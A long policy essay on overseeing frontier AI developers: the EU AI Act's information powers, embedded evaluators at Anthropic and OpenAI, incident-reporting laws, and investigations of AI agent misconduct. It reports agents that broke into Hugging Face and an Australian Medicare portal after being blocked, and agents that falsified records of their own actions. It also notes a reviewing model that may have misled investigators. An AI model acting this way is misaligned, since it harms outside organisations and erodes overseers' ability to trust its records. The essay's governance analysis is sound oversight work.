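The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a right to information from companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, whether or not those companies agree. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Its AI Office may hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a formal request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

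Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this if the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

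The European Commission made its first binding requests in August 2026, when its powers to enforce these rules took effect. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission's rights have gaps that embedded evaluators could fill. Neither article mentions interviews with staff. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no right to examine a model used only inside the company. A developer can also resist less openly by answering written requests narrowly, because the Commission has to know roughly what exists before it can ask for it.

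A private shared body couldn't invoke Articles 91 and 92 itself, but the Commission could appoint some of the body's staff as experts if they were sufficiently independent of the developers. Those staff would then have a legal right to examine a model that its developer might otherwise withhold.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators might see more than the Commission can ask for, because they work among a developer's staff and can notice things nobody thought to request. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic said it would do so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would follow, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

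Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what such arrangements should include. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five main points:

- Evaluators should be independent. No developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
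- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and to publish their findings after a time-limited process in which the company can redact only a few kinds of sensitive information.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by threatening their funding.
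- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties can be an exception.

Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, falls short on independence. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture has the staff and experience to work inside large companies, but it also has an interest in keeping Anthropic as a client.

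Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes much closer to the Forum's conditions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, and it can request redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators must be independent of the company and so can't, for example, own its shares.

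METR is so far the only evaluator with this top level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A developer could therefore advertise a long list of outside evaluators even if most of them see fairly little.

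OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said it would give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements from the evaluator's side. The blogger thezvi collected the terms of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the agreements. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but most of the article's criticisms draw on documents that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

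| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it (six people, four months) | OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, and approves the staff Apollo talks to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
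| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (six weeks) | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of this gives evaluators the same access as an employee, and Transluce acknowledges this about its own agreement. Von Arx told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the pilots and thinks all four organisations were good choices.

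OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims. This reply has some merit, because an evaluator with a narrow question and the right data may learn more than one with broad access and no plan. But Altman promised employee-like access, and the company chose the narrow questions together with the people who would answer them.

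OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilots may well satisfy the accord, whose terms are weaker than what Altman asked for, but nobody outside OpenAI can enforce either promise.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that the misconduct went further than sharing it with an outside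 group.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

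Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Wang warned that colleagues would now expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

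OpenAI responded on 9 October with a statement, which Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It didn't describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private. It promised to continue working with outside assessors.

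Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information was shared. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened. METR was one of the four organisations in the November announcement, although its assignment was narrow.

The episode does reveal a gap in the Forum's conditions, which would protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the employees who talk to them. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI recognises employees' right to report to government agencies but distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. METR isn't a government agency, and SAFA wouldn't be one either, so an engineer who shows either of them an alarming log has to guess whether OpenAI would treat that as raising a concern or revealing a trade secret.

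Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. These rules guard against rumour and leaks, but they also prevent an employee from raising a problem with the evaluators without management knowing.

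A shared body could ask its members to let employees answer any question from the body's staff. The staff would be responsible for keeping the answers confidential, and the developer couldn't discipline employees for giving them. The developer would lose some control over its secrets but would know exactly who had received them.

### When access doesn't produce evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluators' results useful once they have access. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, more logs would have been little help because the team couldn't read all the ones it had. The three researchers, two of them from METR, initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a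 human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports.

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. It didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems.

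Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal and to give its overall conclusions, but it conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Even the full evidence was inconclusive. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR estimated that progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Better access to Anthropic's systems wouldn't settle which models belong in the comparison.

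A shared body, unlike a single evaluator, could give the same confidential evidence to a second team and have it repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's answer. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would learn whether two groups of specialists had drawn the same conclusion. The developer would have to let a few more people see the evidence.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

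Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

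The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish some of the details, but a poor reason to withhold them from evaluators, and Anthropic did show them to METR. Companies can also easily apply this argument too broadly, because almost any fact about how a company trains its models might help a competitor, and usually only the company can say how much. A third party, such as an arbitrator with technical training, could read the disputed passages and decide.

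Trade secrets are a bigger problem for a shared body than for a single evaluator, because its members compete with each other. An evaluator who spent the spring at OpenAI and the summer at Google would arrive at Google knowing OpenAI's methods. The body would need to bar staff from sharing what they learn at one developer with any other, except for urgent safety warnings. It would also need a waiting period before an evaluator could take a job with a rival. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots already cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

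Security concerns justify controlling how evaluators work more than they justify keeping evaluators out. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Evaluators are also plausible targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The usual precaution is to keep sensitive material in the developer's building. OpenAI will screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before they work at OpenAI on devices it provides.

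If evaluators work at the developer's site, the shared body doesn't need a central store of models, which would attract spies, but the evaluators depend more on the developer. The developer may be able to see which files they open if it supplies their laptops, and it can turn away a known critic if it approves the staff. A government agency could vet the evaluators instead, as it does for people who handle classified information. The shared body could then send any of its cleared staff to any member developer, which could object only on grounds fixed in advance.

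User privacy justifies a narrower limit. Most tests of a model don't require customers' conversations, and the Forum's letter and Anthropic's terms both make an exception for customer data. Investigating an agent that harmed a customer is harder, because the records of what the agent did may themselves be customer data. The developer can remove names or ask the customer for permission, and someone other than the developer should check that it removed only the names.

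FINRA and the EU generally protect confidential information by putting duties on whoever handles it, so that a firm can't withhold a document just because it is secret. FINRA's Rule 8210 requires firms to encrypt data they hand over on portable devices. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. An AI body could adopt similar duties by contract, with damages for leaks, although money would not make the information secret again once a rival had it.

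Some of these disputes can also resolve with time, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. A body that kept the sealed evidence could release it on a fixed date unless the developer showed that it was still sensitive. This would put the burden of proof on the developer rather than on outsiders seeking disclosure.

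## Incident reports and investigations

Evaluators who spend six weeks inside a developer will miss anything that goes wrong after they leave. To learn from incidents, a shared body needs developers to report them promptly and someone to investigate them. California requires developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but both states define these incidents narrowly. For example, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health website without permission in June 2026, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it under either law.

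### What developers have to report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
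- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The term covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

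New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same four definitions and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

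Only the deception clause can cover an event that hasn't yet caused serious harm, and the developer judges whether it applies. The break-in at Hugging Face is a borderline case. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from it. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, in a test that wasn't meant to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the falsification was too minor to raise the risk of a catastrophe.

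A shared body could ask developers to report much more by defining incidents more broadly, for example as any event in which an agent acts outside its authorised limits. The difficulty would be the number of reports, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the break-in, and many agents overstep in trivial ways. One solution would be to require a prompt report whenever an agent reaches someone else's systems without permission, and a periodic count of lesser violations inside the developer's own systems. Both states already require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

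### When the clock starts and who receives the report

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, and that period can start earlier. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

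The wording matters as much as the number of days. A company in California could spend weeks establishing whether a suspicious event was a critical safety incident, and argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished. New York's reasonable-belief test makes this harder. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislators got her to accept the stricter version.

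A 72-hour deadline is reasonable because the first report can be short. Both states ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend the report as they learn more.

Neither reporting deadline starts to run until the developer notices something, which favors a company that seldom reads its logs. A shared body could require members to review their agents' activity at fixed intervals and ask evaluators to check that they do.

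Californian developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will recover its costs from large developers. The public can also report incidents to either office. Public-records laws don't apply to developers' reports in either state, though officials can share these reports with other parts of government. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

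A developer that also belonged to a shared body might have to report the same incident three times. Both states can instead accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, which can be a guidance document rather than a law. If a federal agency issued guidance telling developers to report to a shared body, the states could in principle accept it, although New York would still want copies. A private body would then have a useful role in a mandatory system, even though it could not itself punish a late report.

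### Near misses and protection from penalty

Near misses are usually more common than accidents and can reveal the same weaknesses, but often only the developer knows that one has happened. Reporting it may give a regulator grounds for a fine, a victim's lawyer evidence for a lawsuit and a competitor material for its marketing, while staying silent will probably have no consequences. Confidentiality reduces the danger from competitors and journalists, but a company that fears a fine also needs assurance about how the regulator will use its report.

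The United States has offered people who report aviation safety problems confidentiality and some protection from penalties since 1976. NASA collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, though the regulator can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

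NASA doesn't regulate pilots, so they can report near misses to it without admitting them to the agency that could suspend them. A shared AI body could similarly be a good recipient of near-miss reports. Its lack of power over developers makes it weak in most other respects, but they would have less to fear from reporting to it.

Critics object that protecting developers who report incidents can shield negligence. A developer that had ignored repeated warnings about its controls could report the latest failure promptly and claim credit for honesty. Limited-use protection partly addresses this objection, because it restricts how a regulator can use the report against the company that made it but still lets the regulator prove negligence with other evidence.

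In aviation, radar and air traffic controllers also record what aircraft do, so there is often evidence besides the report. An AI developer may hold the only record of what its agents did. If the protection covered the logs as well as the report, the regulator might have nothing left to use. The protection should cover only what the developer writes in its report, and the logs should remain open to any investigator with a legal right to them. The protection should also exclude deliberate violations, repeated failures of the same kind and late reports.

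The case for protection is stronger for employees than for companies. Losing a licence ends a pilot's livelihood, but a large developer could pay New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report, $1 million, from a few minutes' revenue. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reason, made other employees more anxious about speaking to outsiders. A near-miss system that accepted reports from individual engineers and kept their names from their employers could reveal events that management would rather not report.

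### Keeping the evidence

An aircraft crash leaves wreckage to examine, but an AI developer can overwrite an agent's logs during routine maintenance or retire the model before anyone has studied it. California's and New York's reporting rules don't require developers to preserve the logs or the model. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

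The Hugging Face inquiry had gaps in its evidence. On 6 July, before the break-in, OpenAI replaced an internal system while fixing a security problem, and the replacement erased messages that agents had left there. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were missing no critical steps from that period. The main set of messages they studied came from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then agents had gained enough access to alter the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought agents were unlikely to have done so on a significant scale, but couldn't rule it out.

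A shared body could adopt a rule that developers preserve evidence as soon as they suspect an incident. The developer would keep the exact version of the model and copy the logs, prompts and tool settings to storage that neither its agents nor its product teams could change. To prove later that nobody had altered the files, it could send the body a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the files that would come out different if recalculated after an edit. The hash wouldn't reveal trade secrets, because nobody can reconstruct the files from it. But it proves only that the files haven't changed since the developer calculated it, so the developer would have to send it quickly.

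### Two American investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its investigators can enter an accident site, examine the wreckage and inspect a company's records. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. But it can't write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It makes recommendations, and regulators and companies decide whether to adopt them.

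This combination suits an investigator because companies have to answer its questions but have less to fear from it, since it can't punish them. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's final report as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collect.

The closest equivalent in computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. Its members came from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to answer its questions.

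The Cyber Board still achieved a good deal in its review of a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, with Microsoft's cooperation. The board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had also published a mistaken explanation of how the attackers probably obtained a crucial digital key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, which gave it an unusually strong reason to cooperate. A company with fewer government contracts, or a more embarrassing secret, might have refused.

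The Cyber Board also had a weak legal foundation. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies. A President can't abolish the Transportation Board as easily, because Congress created it by statute.

A private AI body would start with no more power than the Cyber Board. Its members could agree by contract to preserve and hand over evidence after an incident, but the body couldn't compel outsiders, such as cloud providers or a victim's contractors, to do the same. Congress could give a public investigator subpoena power and let it borrow staff from the private body. The law needed for this would be narrower than one that set up a licensing system for frontier models.

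### Admitting the companies as parties

The Transportation Board has only about 400 employees and can't keep specialists in every aircraft engine and braking system, so it invites organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved in an accident to join the investigation as parties. After an airliner crash, these might include the airline, the manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union. They supply technical experts, who work in groups under the board's investigators and help establish the facts. The board excludes lawyers and insurers. Parties can propose conclusions, but the board's staff analyse the evidence and its members vote on the cause.

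Letting a company help investigate its own accident is risky. Its engineers know which records exist and which tests would embarrass the company, and they see evidence before the victims' families do. The company may also face lawsuits over the accident. The board reduces the risk by admitting parties with opposing interests, so a manufacturer that blames the pilots has to convince the pilots' union.

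The board also forbids parties to release information about an investigation without its approval. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly discussed the crash and the role of its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The board finished the investigation anyway. In a separate inquiry in 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed the inquiry with reporters, but let it remain a party.

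An AI investigator would need the developer's engineers even more, because much of the evidence makes sense only to people who know how the company trains and runs its models. The investigator should also include the organisation that the agent harmed. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in and strong reason to challenge a convenient explanation from OpenAI. Experts from a rival developer would be useful too, but OpenAI could reasonably object to Google or Anthropic engineers reading its logs.

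### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and set many of the terms. It reached an agreement with METR on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the events, and the investigators arrived that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research joined them under contract.

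The agreement limited them to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six of these resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several matters that a public investigator would probably consider essential:

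- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- how it arose in training, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised security
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

OpenAI shared information generously within these limits. It first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this sample was limited, OpenAI invited them back twice and expanded the set to about 1,300 transcripts, which they believed covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

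The investigators had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't get it directly from the company's systems. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again, and METR considers such tests part of a thorough inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* lists the access METR thinks investigators need, including running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

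METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models to analyse the evidence. They estimated that they used about $400,000 in credits. METR's policy allows this, and the credits had no use beyond the inquiry. The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's technology was a more serious weakness. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the break-in ran on the same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A shared body could check such work by running another company's model on the developer's machines.

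OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the public report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, clarity and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted the removal.

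In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relations with companies. They knew that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate accidents involving Boeing aircraft without the company's invitation.

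OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's investigators hadn't seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope, but readers could easily have assumed they had verified it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board. The commenter thought legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory for incidents above a certain severity. Developers might respond to compulsion by writing less down and sending lawyers to every interview. But voluntary inquiries can continue for lesser incidents, and developers have the most reason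 to restrict questions about the most serious ones.

### Warning other developers

Neither California nor New York requires anyone to warn other developers after an incident. Officials can pass reports only to other parts of government, and an anonymised annual summary will usually come too late to prevent a repeat. METR's public report was much more detailed, but it appeared more than six weeks after the break-in.

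News of an incident can prompt competitors to check their own systems. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar cases on Australian sites (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026). Anthropic could run this review because the break-in was public.

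A shared body could send a warning within a day or two, long before an investigation had established the cause. The warning would only need to describe the unwanted behaviour, the conditions in which it appeared and the signs that other developers should look for in their logs. It could omit the developer's name, although competitors might guess it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement since 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which the shared body could build on.

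Some warnings would also help attackers, especially if they described a weakness that other developers hadn't yet fixed. The body could restrict those warnings to named security staff at each company and publish them later. It would need a way to warn developers outside its membership too, since an open-weight developer or a Chinese company could have the same weakness.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicines. After a government website blocked its access to some data, the agent entered an old portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme. According to Infobae, the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. The statistics were aggregated, and the government believes the agent saw no personal information.

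The access took place on 18 June in the United States, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents submitted to the Australian parliament, which indicate that the company had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 83 days after the Australian date of the access.

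Neither state's deadline runs from the access itself. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI's notice compares with the American deadlines as follows:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 27 August | 14 days late |
| New York: 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | 15 August | 26 days late |
| Both states: 24 hours | Discovery of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 13 August | Doesn't apply, as nobody was in danger |

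But these deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, and the Medicare case probably doesn't meet any of the four definitions. Nobody stole or altered a model's weights, nobody died or was injured, and there was no catastrophe. The agent ignored a website's refusal, but no published evidence suggests that it deceived OpenAI to escape the company's monitoring, or that it made a catastrophe materially more likely. So OpenAI would not have broken either law by missing both deadlines, even if New York's had been in force. The case does clearly meet the broader definition of an incident as an AI system acting outside its authorised limits.

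The two laws also don't address notifying the victim. A developer that reported promptly to California's Office of Emergency Services would have complied even if it told Services Australia nothing. When OpenAI did write to the Australian government, it used a public inbox for security researchers' tip-offs, which staff reportedly checked once a day. A shared body could require members to notify any organisation whose systems an agent has entered, and keep a list of people to call in each government.

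Slow detection accounted for more of the delay than slow reporting. OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the access and another 29 to report it. Even if it had reported exactly at New York's deadline, the government would have heard nothing for about 57 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response hadn't been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this was why the company had been much faster to notice another unauthorised access, to a database of crime statistics in New South Wales, which it reported to the state government within 48 hours.

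### Australia's Rapid Review and proposed regulator

In September, the Australian government ordered a Rapid Review of the incident, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 10 November, the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Piper Alderman reports that the review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that departs from what a model's developer or user intended. Such a rule would almost certainly cover the Medicare case, because it wouldn't depend on deaths or billion-dollar losses.

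The government announced its plan for a new AI regulator on the same day. Frontier AI companies would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. They would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, and respond when the government updates its standards. The Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the regulator with technical expertise.

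OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their support doesn't commit them to particular terms, because the government hasn't decided what counts as a notifiable incident, how quickly companies must report or how large the penalties will be. When the government consults on these details, developers can argue for a narrow definition of an incident, like those in California's and New York's laws.

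The treatment of near misses is also unsettled. The Rapid Review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and a parliamentary committee has proposed expanding Australia's existing limited-use protections. The government has accepted the review's recommendation, but its announcement of the new duties mentioned neither proposal.

The government is also considering harsher criminal laws, which could discourage early reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare hack* describes one option as an offence of failing to prevent an AI system's misconduct. A company that feared prosecution might ask its lawyers before it told anyone about a near miss. According to the same article, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which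 would help if it also covered prosecution. The article also says the Australian Federal Police hadn't opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. The duties would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, so the threat of losing Australian customers could help enforce them. But an agent can enter an Australian website from anywhere, including during training, and if its developer has no business in Australia, the government could again have to wait for the developer to email it.

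## Setting common standards and tests

Australia has not yet defined which incidents AI companies must report, and whoever drafts the definition will largely decide whether a case like the Medicare breach counts. Drafting such definitions is part of setting standards. A standard is a rule specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a company has met it, and many AI companies' commitments aren't that specific. On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended King Charles's launch of a set of AI principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one of the principles: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a company had broken this principle.

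A shared body could turn such principles into definitions, tests and pass marks without controlling developers' budgets. It would first have to settle who must follow the standards, who writes them and who can change them.

### Which developers a standard covers

Most rules for frontier AI apply above a threshold of training computation. California's is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common approximation for a language model is

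C ≈ 6 × N × D

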